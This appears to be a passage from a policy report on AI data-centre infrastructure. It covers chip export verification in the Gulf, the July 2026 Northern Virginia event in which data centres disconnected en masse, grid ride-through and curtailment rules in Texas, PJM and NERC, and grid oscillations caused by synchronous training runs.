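| Limits on Chinese customers | In force above a threshold | Very little, because the operator holds the records |
| American operators | Promised in 2025 | Company announcements, but not who has access to the servers |
| Staff vetting | Absent from the July rule | Nothing |
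| Chip counts | Absent from the July rule | Only a rough estimate of the site's size |
| Location checks | Absent from the July rule | Roughly where a chip is, if it responds |
| Limits on which models a site hosts | Absent from the July rule | Nothing |

The limit on Chinese customers dates from November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, less than a thousandth of the capacity of a site like Colossus 2. An operator could exceed it with no change visible from outside, so enforcement depends on customer records. The American and Emirati governments promised in 2025 to strengthen checks on customers'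 identities.

An inspector who can get into the building can easily check whether chips are missing. If 1% of a site's 100,000 chips were gone, an inspector who picked 300 serial numbers at random from the shipping records and asked to see those chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Power estimates based on satellite images, like Epoch AI's, are far too rough to reveal the loss of 1,000 chips, so they can't replace a visit.

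Location checks would let an inspector do part of this remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 km away. With a server in Abu Dhabi, that would rule out China, which is more than 2,000 km away at its nearest point, but not southern Iran. More servers in different places would narrow the area. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed to require location checks for exported AI chips.

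The method has two main weaknesses. A smuggler can disconnect a chip, in which case the inspector knows that something is wrong but not where the chip has gone. Someone who extracts the secret key can have another computer near the server answer in the chip's place. Even an accurate reply shows only where the chip is, so G42 could pass every location check while renting its chips to a forbidden customer.

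Outsiders cannot tell which models a site is running. The November rule deleted the American export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. For now, the companies that own the models largely decide which ones to send to Abu Dhabi.

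## Northern Virginia, July 2026: data centres leave the grid at once

Data centres close together on one electricity grid can share a weakness, even in a country at peace. Northern Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, a power line there failed, and within about 90 seconds dozens of data centres had switched to their own batteries and generators, according to the Uptime Institute's *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (2026). Demand on the grid fell by about 3,800 MW, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. The grid operator, PJM, which serves 67 million people between Washington and Chicago, says it has never had a larger event of this kind.

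### The failed line

The line runs at 230,000 volts (230 kV) and belongs to Dominion Energy, the local utility. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's preliminary findings alongside Dominion's. A wire had pulled out of the metal sleeve that anchored it, and Dominion thinks the sleeve overheated because someone had not tightened the bolts on a connection properly. The loose wire caused a short circuit between two of the line's three phases, just outside a substation.

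Circuit breakers disconnected the line in two to three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds, and the voltage nearby dipped for that long. PJM found no stuck breakers or faulty relays.

Most faults on overhead lines are brief, such as when lightning strikes or a branch touches the wire. Utilities therefore set their breakers to reconnect a line automatically, which engineers call reclosing. Customers notice a flicker at most if the fault has gone, but if it remains, each reclosing causes another short circuit and another voltage dip. Dominion's breakers reclosed immediately and then, after pauses, twice more at each end of the line before staying open.

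Dominion logged a loss of 2,970 MW of demand at 07:56:33, just after the fourth dip, and a further loss of 1,099 MW at 07:57:40, just after the sixth and last dip. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

Published totals for the loss differ because they measure different things. On the day, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported more than 3,000 MW. PJM later found that demand across its territory had fallen by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. In Dominion's zone alone, it fell by 3,869 MW, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW, a loss of more than a fifth of the zone's demand. Dominion's two steps add up to 4,069 MW.

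Demand elsewhere in PJM was probably rising at that hour, which would explain why the drop looks about 90 MW smaller across the whole territory than in Dominion's zone. The two steps may add up to more because some buildings had already reconnected before others disconnected. The timings also differ, since PJM's reading of 96,205 MW dates from 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion logged the second step. A final report might divide the loss differently.

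### Why losing demand disturbs a grid

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. When 3,800 MW of demand disappears, the turbines still receive the same amount of steam or gas, and the surplus energy makes them spin faster, which raises the frequency of the alternating current. On 22 July the frequency rose by 0.15%, from about 60 Hz to 60.092 Hz. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, aims to keep it within 0.036 Hz of its normal value, according to Grid Status' *Byte Blackouts*.

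Generators across most of eastern North America turn in step, so the frequency rose across the whole region. Ting Labs, which monitors power quality with 1.4 million sensors, detected the rise thousands of miles away.

PJM measures its imbalance by its area control error, which is roughly the difference between the power it is sending to neighbouring grids and the amount it has agreed to send, adjusted for frequency. The error jumped from −246 MW to +3,928 MW. Flows to neighbouring grids grew from 2,119 MW to 5,304 MW in half a minute, so those grids absorbed most of the surplus at first. PJM ordered power stations to reduce output and brought the error back within its limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes the standard allows.

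Voltage rises for a different reason. Some voltage is lost as power travels along a line, and utilities make up for it with capacitor banks, which raise the voltage near the customers. When customers disconnect, less power flows and less voltage is lost, but the capacitors stay on, so the voltage climbs above normal. Some of Dominion's capacitor banks switched off automatically on 22 July. Operators also connected reactors, which lower the voltage, and nearby generators helped to reduce it.

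These effects are mostly local. Ting Labs recorded large voltage swings mainly in northern Virginia and Maryland, where people told the company their lights had flickered and their air conditioners and refrigerators had made noises.

PJM attributes the second group of departures to the high voltage. If that is right, one group of data centres leaving the grid can cause another to leave, and a larger first group might cause more to leave. But Dominion also logged two reclosings in the 15 seconds before the second loss, and the voltage dips they caused may have been responsible instead. In that case, the second group would have left even if the first had stayed connected. The preliminary findings don't settle the cause.

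### Three dips in a minute

Bauer (2025) reports in *Data Center Event* that data centre operators told NERC they design to the ITIC curve, an industry guideline for how computer equipment should handle voltage disturbances. Equipment should tolerate a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds, a dip to 70% of normal for half a second and a dip to 80% for ten seconds. A dip to 30% for 50 milliseconds exceeds these limits, so a UPS has to take over.

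A battery UPS normally returns the servers to grid power soon after the voltage recovers, but a rotary UPS starts its diesel engine and usually stays on it until someone switches the building back by hand. Many data centres also have controls that count voltage dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they move the site to backup power until staff reconnect it.

NERC learned about these counting schemes after a similar event on 10 July 2024. NERC's *Incident Review* describes how a lightning arrester failed on another 230 kV line in Dominion's zone. The breakers' attempts to reclose turned one fault into six within 82 seconds. Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and reduced the voltage to 25% to 40% of normal.

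Data centres disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid, in every case through their own equipment rather than the utility's. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third voltage dip and stayed off the grid for hours. Frequency reached 60.047 Hz and voltage reached 107% of normal, but neither endangered the grid.

The line faults in 2024 and 2026 followed almost exactly the same timetable.

| Fault on the line | Seconds after first fault, July 2024 | Seconds after first fault, July 2026 |
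|---|---|---|
| First fault | 0 | 0 |
| Immediate reclosing | 0.5 | About 1 or less |
| Second reclosing, one end | 15.9 | 16 |
| Second reclosing, other end | 21.3 | 21 |
| Third reclosing, one end | 76.2 | 76 |
| Third reclosing, other end | 81.7 | 81 |

In both years the third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, well inside the one-minute window. In January 2025, NERC had advised utilities to consider sensitive customers when setting up reclosing. Dominion seems to have kept the same timings, at least on the line that failed in 2026.

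Counting schemes are therefore a likely explanation for the 2026 event too, although PJM has said only that the cause was probably the way data centres respond to voltage disturbances. This time the load came back within half an hour rather than after several hours. Staff may have become quicker at reconnecting it, or more of it may have been on equipment that reconnects automatically.

In principle, either Dominion or the data centres could break this pattern with a fairly small change. After the first fault and the immediate reclosing, the dips come in pairs, with about five seconds between the two dips in each pair. If Dominion waited just over a minute between one pair and the next, no minute would contain more than two dips, but the line would take longer to restore whenever the immediate reclosing failed. Data centres could instead count dips over ten seconds rather than sixty, since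 no ten-second period in 2024 contained more than two. Neither change would help much at sites with a rotary UPS, which can leave the grid at the first dip.

### Many small sites, one large loss

According to Bauer, the data centres that left the grid in July 2024 had about 60 separate connections at 25 to 30 substations, and the loss at each ranged from 2 to 85 MW. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a large power station, so even the largest of these losses would hardly have mattered on its own.

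But a dip reaches every building in the area at almost the same moment, and buildings with similar settings respond the same way. Dominion identifies two main groups of data centres in Northern Virginia, one in Loudoun County with a maximum load of 4,248 MW and one in Prince William County with 2,186 MW. Both lost load on 22 July, and the total loss was equal to about 60% of their combined maximum.

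Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at AWS but was writing in a personal capacity, explains in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that this happened because companies copied the same reference designs from one campus to the next. The designs' protection settings dated from when data centres were too small to affect the grid, and nobody coordinated them with one another or with the utility's reclosing.

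This is a common-cause failure, as in the Gulf, although a much milder one. Availability zones in the same cloud region have separate generators, but a single voltage dip may affect several zones. A customer who keeps copies in three zones around Northern Virginia could have all three running on diesel at once.

*A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) describes another event in the same area on 17 February 2025, when about 40 data centres switched to backup power after a high-voltage line malfunctioned. PJM puts the drop in demand at about 1,500 MW, while Gadget Review's *What Happens To The Power Grid* gives 2,000 MW. PJM's figure is the better one because PJM runs the grid and measures the demand on it.

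*Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) lists four such events in Ireland, increasing in size from 74 MW in January 2022 to 387 MW in May 2025. Demand on the whole island peaks at roughly 7,500 MW, so the May 2025 event removed at least 5% of demand, a larger share than PJM lost in 2026.

Other industries can also cause sudden losses of demand. When a breaker failed in West Texas in December 2022, the grid lost about 1,560 MW of demand, and oil and gas facilities accounted for more of it than computing and other large electronic loads did.

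The new AI campuses could cause an event of this size even if no nearby data centres disconnected. The computers at New Carlisle alone use more than two thirds as much power as the total load lost in July 2024.

### Whether the data centres left too early

Savalia writes that the equipment in each building "did exactly what it was set to do". Switching to backup is a cheap way for the operator to make sure the servers keep running. A 25 MW building, about the average size of the connections lost in 2024, uses roughly 3,100 litres of diesel in half an hour on generators, which costs perhaps $3,000. If the building runs AI models, shutting down instead would lose the operator about $67,500 in revenue per hour, at the rate estimated earlier. The disturbance from leaving the grid falls on power stations and other customers rather than the operator.

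Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, disagrees with the settings. He says the data centres should have stayed connected because the breakers had cleared the fault normally, and "we feel they are disconnecting too early". He compares them with wind and solar farms, whose electronics also used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members agreed voluntary guidelines for those farms in 2019. According to Utility Dive, PJM is now considering requirements for data centres, and federal standards are also on the way.

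The 2024 measurements support Bernabeu as far as the servers are concerned. Voltage was low for a total of about a third of a second across the six dips. A UPS battery with five minutes of charge could have covered that almost 900 times over, so the servers had little need to run on diesel for hours.

Cooling is a better reason to leave the grid. Chillers and pumps often have no UPS, so a dip too short to affect the servers can still stop them. Operators told NERC that cooling is critical after a disturbance. After three dips in 16 seconds, a site may be safer restarting its chillers on steady generator power than staying on the grid and risking a fourth dip. But switching to generators can also interrupt cooling. A hall whose cooling system has backup power and a chilled-water reserve could stay cool through the dips without leaving the grid.

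Savalia defends the individual buildings, but he also wants the industry to drop counting schemes that keep a campus off the grid for hours. In return, he asks utilities to publish their reclosing timings, because data centre operators cannot adapt their settings to a sequence they don't know. Although their verdicts differ, he and Bernabeu agree that a setting can be sensible for one building and still be a bad choice for 60 of them.

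### What happened to the AI services

No AI developer or cloud company is known to have reported an outage from the event. PJM, Dominion and Ting Labs mention no loss of service at any data centre, but they were measuring the grid and could see little of what happened inside the buildings. Savalia says that in a successful transfer the site keeps computing without dropping a transaction. The load returned within half an hour, which is consistent with that description but is only indirect evidence. Nobody has published how much AI work the affected buildings were doing, and operators have little reason to announce a brief failure in one hall.

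A few such failures would be unsurprising. If the affected load was in halls that each need four 2.5 MW generators and have one spare, there were about 380 halls. With the 2% chance of a generator failing to start used earlier, one or two of them would have had too few working generators. Those halls could have gone back to the grid on 22 July because the rest of it was still working, but they could not have done so in a blackout.

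Losing one hall would only reduce the capacity for inference, but it could send a training run back to its last checkpoint.

### If more load left at once

After the earlier events, Mike Bryson of PJM asked what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 MW disconnected at once. The grid has now withstood a loss in that range. In Reuters' *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025), John Moura of NERC warned that the grid was not designed to withstand the loss of 1,500 MW data centres. It withstood a loss two and a half times that size, which suggests a wider margin than his warning implied, at least under the conditions that morning.

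Those conditions were probably favourable. Demand was close to 100,000 MW, so many power stations were running and could reduce their output. On a mild spring night demand would be much lower, so the same loss would be a larger share of it. More power stations would also be running near their minimum output. Batteries could absorb some of the surplus, but PJM had only about 400 MW of them in early 2025, according to Grid Status.

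The main danger is that generators also disconnect to prevent damage if the voltage or frequency goes too high. If enough of them did so, the surplus would turn into a shortage. In the Spanish blackout of 2025, rising voltage caused generators to disconnect one after another. Alison Silverstein, a former adviser to the chairman of the US energy regulator, told Reuters that data centres could cause cascading outages across an entire region.

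NERC also worries about data centres reconnecting all at once. If 3,800 MW of demand returned just after PJM had told power stations to reduce output, the grid would suddenly be short of power. Data centres would have to reconnect in stages, at a pace agreed with the grid operator.

A regional blackout would also harm the data centres, even those well protected against the first dip. Running 3,800 MW on diesel takes about 950,000 litres an hour, or about 30 road tankers, and fuel can be hard to get in a blackout, as Airbus found in Madrid. If the blackout began at eight in the morning, sites with 12 hours of fuel would start to shut down that evening unless they received deliveries.

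## Rules on staying connected and on being cut off: Texas, PJM and the federal regulators

On 9 July 2026, Texas approved a rule requiring large data centres to stay connected to the grid through brief disturbances. Thirteen days later, the data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected from it simultaneously. PJM has since drafted a similar rule, and federal regulators are working on a national one. Grid operators also want to be able to cut data centres off when there is not enough electricity for everyone. A site could therefore have to stay connected through a fault and disconnect during a shortage later the same day.

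### How to read a ride-through curve

A ride-through rule sets how long a site must stay connected during a voltage dip of a given depth. The deeper the dip, the sooner the site may disconnect. Engineers draw the rule as a curve of voltage against time. They give voltage "per unit", as a fraction of its normal value, so 0.9 per unit is 90% of normal.

The Texas rule, NOGRR 282, comes from ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90% of the state's demand. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) contains the final text, which has been in force since 1 August. PJM's (2026) draft, published on 1 September, uses nearly the same voltage limits.

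| Voltage (per unit) | Minimum time connected, Texas | Minimum time connected, PJM draft |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None | None |
| 1.10 to 1.20 | 1 second | 1 second |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.25 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 0.35 | 0.15 seconds | 0.25 seconds |

A site can stay connected without drawing full power throughout. When the voltage is below 0.5 per unit, both rules let the site run its servers from the UPS and draw little or nothing from the grid. But once the voltage recovers to 0.9 per unit, the site must generally be drawing at least 90% of its earlier power within two seconds. A two-second gap does the grid much less harm than the half-hour absence in July.

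The rules are stricter for shallower dips. Under PJM's draft, when the voltage is between 50% and 90% of normal, a site must keep drawing power in proportion to it, so at 70% voltage the site may cut its draw to 70%. Texas will require the same between 50% and 80% from sites that complete their connection agreements after 1 January 2028. A Texas site that can't do this may switch to its own supply, provided it returns to 90% of its previous draw from the grid within half a second of the voltage recovering.

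Both texts also prohibit the dip-counting controls that probably caused the Virginia events. A site whose equipment cannot operate without them must still withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds. The failed lines in 2024 and 2026 each produced six dips in about 82 seconds, so a site that disconnected at the third dip would have broken either rule.

*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) compares the requirements that some utilities set themselves. Dominion requires large data centres to withstand at least six reclosings of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. AEP, another utility in PJM's territory, requires them to withstand only two consecutive voltage disturbances, so a site that disconnects at the third could comply. PJM's draft would allow utilities to set stricter rules than its own but not weaker ones.

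The frequency limits are much easier to meet. Both texts require sites to stay connected indefinitely while the frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds in a band on either side of that range. Even in the July event, the frequency stayed far below 61.2 Hz.

### One dip under both rules

Suppose a 200 MW site uses 40 MW for cooling, and a short circuit cuts its voltage to 30% of nominal for 0.2 seconds. The breakers in Virginia cleared the fault in 0.05 seconds or less, so a dip this long might mean a breaker stuck and a backup had to act.

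Under PJM's draft, the site must stay connected, because the minimum ride-through time is 0.25 seconds. Its cooling is allowed to disconnect because the voltage fell below 0.35 per unit, and PJM would subtract that load from the recovery target. That leaves 160 MW, so the site must be drawing at least 144 MW two seconds after the voltage recovers.

In Texas, the minimum time a site must stay connected is only 0.15 seconds, after which it may disconnect. But Texas also requires operators to set their protection so that the site stays connected for as long as its equipment can. If the equipment could last 0.2 seconds, the operator could not program the site to disconnect at 0.15 seconds.

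The rules can be harder to meet in a shallower voltage dip. When voltage falls to 0.40 per unit for 0.2 seconds, both rules require the site to stay connected, and neither exempts the cooling. If the chillers dropped out and took several minutes to restart, the site would return to only 160 MW, 80% of its earlier load, and would fail the test even if every server kept running.

### What existing sites cannot meet

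Many existing sites would fail for reasons like this. A rotary UPS that stays on diesel until someone switches the building back cannot return to the grid within two seconds. Some battery systems return load to the grid gradually, over ten seconds or more, to avoid overloading a generator. Operators can often fix a slow return or a dip counter by changing settings. Replacing a rotary UPS or making chillers tolerate deep voltage dips is much more work.

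Texas exempts sites that were already running, or had approval to start, by 14 November 2025. It also exempts some that had signed and funded their grid connection by then. An exempt site loses this status if it later makes a change large enough to come under ERCOT's study process for large loads.

PJM's draft would instead give existing sites about a year to comply, or 90 days if PJM found that a site was contributing to problems such as voltage collapse or a cascading loss of load. One part of the draft sets the general deadline at 1 November 2027, while another sets it at a year and 61 days after PJM files the rule. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) gives the filing date as 16 November, so the second deadline would fall in mid-January 2028. PJM has said it is looking at extensions, and the federal regulator must still approve the rule.

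The two approaches suit different grids. A rule for new sites can prevent much of the growth in risk, which may be enough where most of the load has yet to be connected. In Northern Virginia, a Texas-style exemption for existing sites would let most of the data centres that disconnected from the grid do so again.

### Why the national standard has no voltage limits yet

NERC's standards become mandatory in the United States only once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions, including collecting data centres' UPS settings, studying the sudden loss of many sites at once and installing fault recorders. Through an earlier alert, NERC had found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads.

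The May alert went to grid companies, because data centres were not yet on NERC's register of organisations that must follow its standards. Grid companies had to report on their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty for ignoring the recommended actions.

FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order of 16 July, required NERC to file its first mandatory standards for data centres by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. NERC had already proposed a similar timetable, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary one could give.

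*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes three draft standards. CLO-001 covers connection studies and requires owners to supply computer models of their sites, including the settings that would disconnect the sites from the grid. CLO-002 requires site operators to share live data, follow the grid operator's instructions and have staff the grid operator can reach. CLO-003 requires fault recorders and a process for coordinating protection settings.

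None of them sets a minimum voltage or time. To finish in 2026, NERC concentrated on procedures it could adapt from existing standards. It left out technical values that were still changing or might need to differ between regions. A separate project will set ride-through limits, and its drafting will continue into 2027. NERC's working group has recommended national voltage limits based on the Texas ones, with some changes, and separate frequency limits for each of the continent's main grids.

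The procedural standards passed their final ballot in October, according to *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November.

Starting with procedures has some value, since fault recorders at each site in July would have helped to show whether high voltage or further dips caused the second group of data centres to disconnect. But recorders don't keep data centres connected, and the load is growing quickly. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) cites NERC figures of about 41,800 MW of active data centre load, with another 37,700 MW due by the end of 2027.

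### How large a site has to be

The size threshold has changed between drafts, and Texas uses a different one again.

| Rule or draft | Minimum size | Minimum connection voltage |
|---|---|---|
| NERC, April 2026 | 20 MW, including at least 1 MW of computing | 60 kV |
| NERC, August 2026 | 50 MW | 100 kV |
| PJM draft, September 2026 | 50 MW | 100 kV |
| Texas | 75 MW | None |

*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) confirms that NERC still had the 50 MW threshold in October. Brinckman reports that this threshold would cover 86% of the data centre load NERC expects by the end of 2027, compared with 80% at 75 MW. At 50 MW, sites totalling about 11,000 MW would still fall outside the rules, nearly three times the load that left the grid in July.

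Small sites matter because many of them can respond to the same voltage dip, as happened in 2024. NERC's draft counts all the buildings at a single location together, even if they have several grid connections, so it should cover many campuses. It would still exclude a lone 40 MW building with the same settings as its larger neighbours.

### The argument over cost

ERCOT bases its case on the many events it has seen since October 2022 in which large computing loads dropped off during faults that the grid's own protection handled correctly. It expects these losses to grow as data centres do, and eventually to threaten the stability of the grid. Texas also has only limited links to neighbouring grids, so it could not do what PJM did in July and send them most of a sudden surplus.

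The industry objected mainly to the speed of the change and to ERCOT's authority to make it. The Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) opposed quick adoption without "a much more substantiated, engineered solution" and asked that engineers from both sides work through the alternatives. The coalition also wanted a later cut-off date for exemptions and, according to ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026), easier terms for cooling equipment. Google supported the coalition's proposals. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers argued that ERCOT had no power to regulate customers and proposed calling the requirements "guidance".

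The final rule kept the November 2025 cut-off but made some allowances. For example, cooling may drop out when the voltage falls below 0.35 per unit, and until 2028 a site may disconnect if the voltage stays above 1.08 per unit for five seconds and could damage its equipment.

ERCOT expects to spend $600,000 to $750,000 a year on extra staff, but that does not include what data centres must spend. A delay could easily cost them more than the equipment. At the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated, a three-month wait for suitable equipment would cost a 100 MW site about $136 million.

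Alan Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells battery systems to data centres and stands to gain from ride-through rules. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, argues that firm rules need not slow construction, and points out that the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to open. Their completion would show that suitable equipment exists, but it would be weaker evidence that manufacturers can supply everyone else in time.

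According to Utility Dive, if a Texas site fails to ride through a disturbance, its owner has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to submit a plan and normally 180 more to carry it out. Texas doesn't fine the site straight away. But if ERCOT thinks a site poses an imminent risk, it can order the site to disconnect until the owner has shown that it complies. Most owners of AI sites would take this threat seriously because of the revenue they could lose.

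### Cutting data centres off in a shortage

When power stations cannot meet demand, a grid operator must cut off some customers or risk a blackout across the whole grid. Utilities have usually rotated these cuts between neighbourhoods. A single large data centre uses as much electricity as several hundred thousand homes, so cutting it off first could keep the power on for many people.

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 partly for this reason. The law applies to customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must be able to cut their demand when ERCOT orders emergency blackouts. Before the blackouts begin, ERCOT may also tell large customers with enough backup generation to use it or reduce their demand. The law also provides for a scheme that pays large customers who volunteer to cut back.

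PJM has found it harder to get similar powers. National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026) reports that PJM expects about 70,000 MW of new large loads by 2038, and that roughly 15,000 MW of generation has closed since 2022. In July, PJM's board backed a plan to buy extra generating capacity and to curtail large loads during shortages. According to POWER Magazine, the plan also included a register of large loads and payments to those told to cut back.

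In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads. Under the plan, PJM would have curtailed large customers that had not brought matching new generation to the grid. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that, in FERC's view, this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. States regulate retail electricity sales, and PJM covers all or part of 13 states, while ERCOT's grid lies within Texas.

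PJM proposed in November to study new large loads and new power stations together in a one-year review. Other grid operators proposed more flexible service for large loads, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). PJM can still order utilities to cut demand in an emergency, but FERC has not approved its plan to target these cuts at data centres that lack matching generation.

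### Stopping without losing the work

Few AI operators would choose to stop just because electricity was expensive. At the revenue estimated earlier, an AI site earns about $2,700 for each megawatt-hour it uses, while wholesale electricity usually costs tens of dollars. Diesel costs roughly $240 per megawatt-hour at the fuel price used earlier, so running the generators is far cheaper than stopping. But they can run only while fuel lasts, and air-quality permits often limit their hours.

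If a site has to stop some of its computers, it is usually best to stop training first. The operator saves a checkpoint, confirms that the copy is complete and then pauses the run. For a model with a trillion parameters, the full training state might be 14 terabytes, because it includes much more than the weights. Storage that can write 100 gigabytes a second would save it in a little over two minutes. Even a UPS that lasts only five minutes leaves enough time for that if the process is automatic, but probably not if someone has to be woken up to start it.

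Pausing the run may not free enough power, because idle chips still use some. To cut power use deeply, the operator has to switch servers off and keep the cooling running until the remaining heat has gone. If the checkpoint is recent, the run repeats almost nothing when it restarts, so the main loss is the time the chips stand idle.

Inference needs more preparation. The operator can send users' requests to another site with spare chips, or slow down less urgent work such as overnight document processing. A service that people depend on in an emergency should keep its local power until another site has taken over. That site needs to be on a different grid, because all the availability zones in one cloud region may face the same shortage.

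The operator also has to reduce its demand gradually. If a 1,000 MW campus obeyed an order by switching to diesel all at once, it would cause the kind of disturbance the ride-through rules are meant to prevent. Restarting everything together could bring the shortage back. PJM plans to develop limits in early 2027 on how quickly large sites may change their demand. Until then, operators and utilities have to agree on a safe pace themselves, preferably before the first emergency.

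## Power swings from synchronous training

A large training run can disturb the grid without a fault or an order from the grid operator. Its power demand rises and falls every few seconds throughout the run, which may last months. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a joint paper by Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, warns that these swings can reach hundreds of megawatts and could damage power plants if they repeat at certain frequencies. There are good measurements of the swings, but the evidence that they could do such damage comes mostly from calculation and simulation.

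### Why demand rises and falls

A training run repeats a cycle of calculating and exchanging results, called an iteration, many thousands of times with all its chips in step. A chip uses close to its full power while calculating, but may use little more than an idle chip while it exchanges results or waits for the others. Saving a checkpoint also pauses calculation, with a similar effect on power use.

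Choukse and colleagues recorded this pattern on racks of H100 chips during a large training job. Depending on the job, power can dip more than once a second or only once every few tens of seconds. Most of the variation they measured was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, meaning each cycle lasted between a third of a second and five seconds.

The steepest changes come when a job starts, ends or crashes. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) shows a power record for a 40 MW cluster in which a fault made demand fall at up to 193.7 MW per second. At that rate, the whole load would disappear in about a fifth of a second. A 200 MW gas turbine used for balancing the grid may change its output by only 0.5 MW per second, so it would need 80 seconds to reduce its output by 40 MW.

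A big grid can easily absorb a single 40 MW drop, since PJM coped with one almost a hundred times larger in July 2026. Small changes that repeat regularly are a different problem, because their effects can add up.

### How small pushes build up

Power grids have several natural frequencies, and small disturbances repeated at one of them can build into large oscillations, an effect called resonance. Generators in two distant regions behave like two weights joined by a spring. If one group speeds up slightly, it sends more power to the other region, and this slows the first group down again, so the two groups sway against each other, usually at less than 1 Hz (one cycle per second). Generators in the same plant or in neighbouring plants can do this at about 1 to 2.5 Hz.

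A large steam turbine has heavy rotating sections connected by lengths of shaft, which can twist back and forth at frequencies from 7 Hz to more than 100 Hz. If the twisting continues long enough, metal fatigue can break the shaft.

Damping removes energy from these movements. When something keeps pushing at a natural frequency, the movement grows until damping removes as much energy in each cycle as the pushes add. For a damping ratio ζ, the final movement is 1/(2ζ) times as large as the same push would cause if applied very slowly, or about 17 times as large when ζ is 3%.

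In January 2019, the output of a faulty power plant in Florida swung by about 200 MW every four seconds, causing an oscillation across the eastern US grid. The oscillation lasted 18 minutes and measured about 50 MW in New England. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) wrongly attributes it to an oscillating load. The paper also says the event damaged generators hundreds of miles away, but Choukse and colleagues say there were no serious disruptions.

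### The size of the push

Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, calculate how much a training run's power draw swings. An H100 uses about 700 W when computing and 100 W when idle, a difference of 600 W. If 90% of the power from the grid reaches the chip, the draw from the grid swings by 600 / 0.9 = 667 W per chip. For 100,000 chips in step, the swing is 66.7 MW and the peak draw is 77.8 MW.

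Suppose the chips calculate for a share *d* of each iteration and pause for the rest. Demand then jumps between two levels. Mathematically, this pattern is the sum of a smooth wave at the repetition frequency and weaker waves, called harmonics, at two, three and more times that frequency. The main wave has an amplitude of

(2 × 66.7 / π) × sin(π*d*) MW.

If *d* is 0.8, the main wave rises about 25 MW above the average and falls the same amount below it. The worst case is *d* = 0.5, where the amplitude is about 42 MW.

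A real cluster of this size would cause smaller power swings, because waiting chips use more power than idle ones and the chips don't all switch at the same moment. But the newest sites are much larger. If chips used 70% of the power at a site the size of Colossus 2, one job running on all of them with no smoothing would cause power swings with an amplitude of about 210 MW, comparable to the Florida disturbance. Colossus 2 serves several companies, so a single job would rarely use all its chips.

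Chaudhary and colleagues then simulated the 100,000-chip cluster on a standard test model of the New England grid, which has a natural frequency of 0.6 Hz. When each training iteration took 1.67 seconds, matching that natural frequency, and the damping ratio was 3%, the grid's frequency moved beyond their limit of 0.05 Hz from normal within ten seconds. It eventually swung 0.075 Hz above and below normal. The July event in Virginia pushed the frequency up by slightly more, but only once. With 5% damping in the simulation, the frequency stayed within the limit.

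Lengthening the iterations to 2.5 seconds reduced the simulated swing to about 0.010 Hz. A developer can do this by changing how much data the chips process in each iteration, which needs no new hardware but may slow training. But a longer iteration isn't always safer, because at about 3.3 seconds the second harmonic is at 0.6 Hz and the swing grows again.

At 3% damping, the largest safe cluster in the model was 66,900 chips, fewer than some companies already use. That limit does not apply to the real eastern grid, because the safe size grows in proportion to the energy stored in the grid's spinning generators. The test model has only 6,100 MW of load, while PJM alone had about 100,000 MW on the morning of the July event. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that limits on the eastern grid would be about three times stricter because its natural frequencies are lower, but their comparison uses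 the stored energy of the small test model. The danger is greater on a small or isolated grid, or at a site that runs on its own generators.

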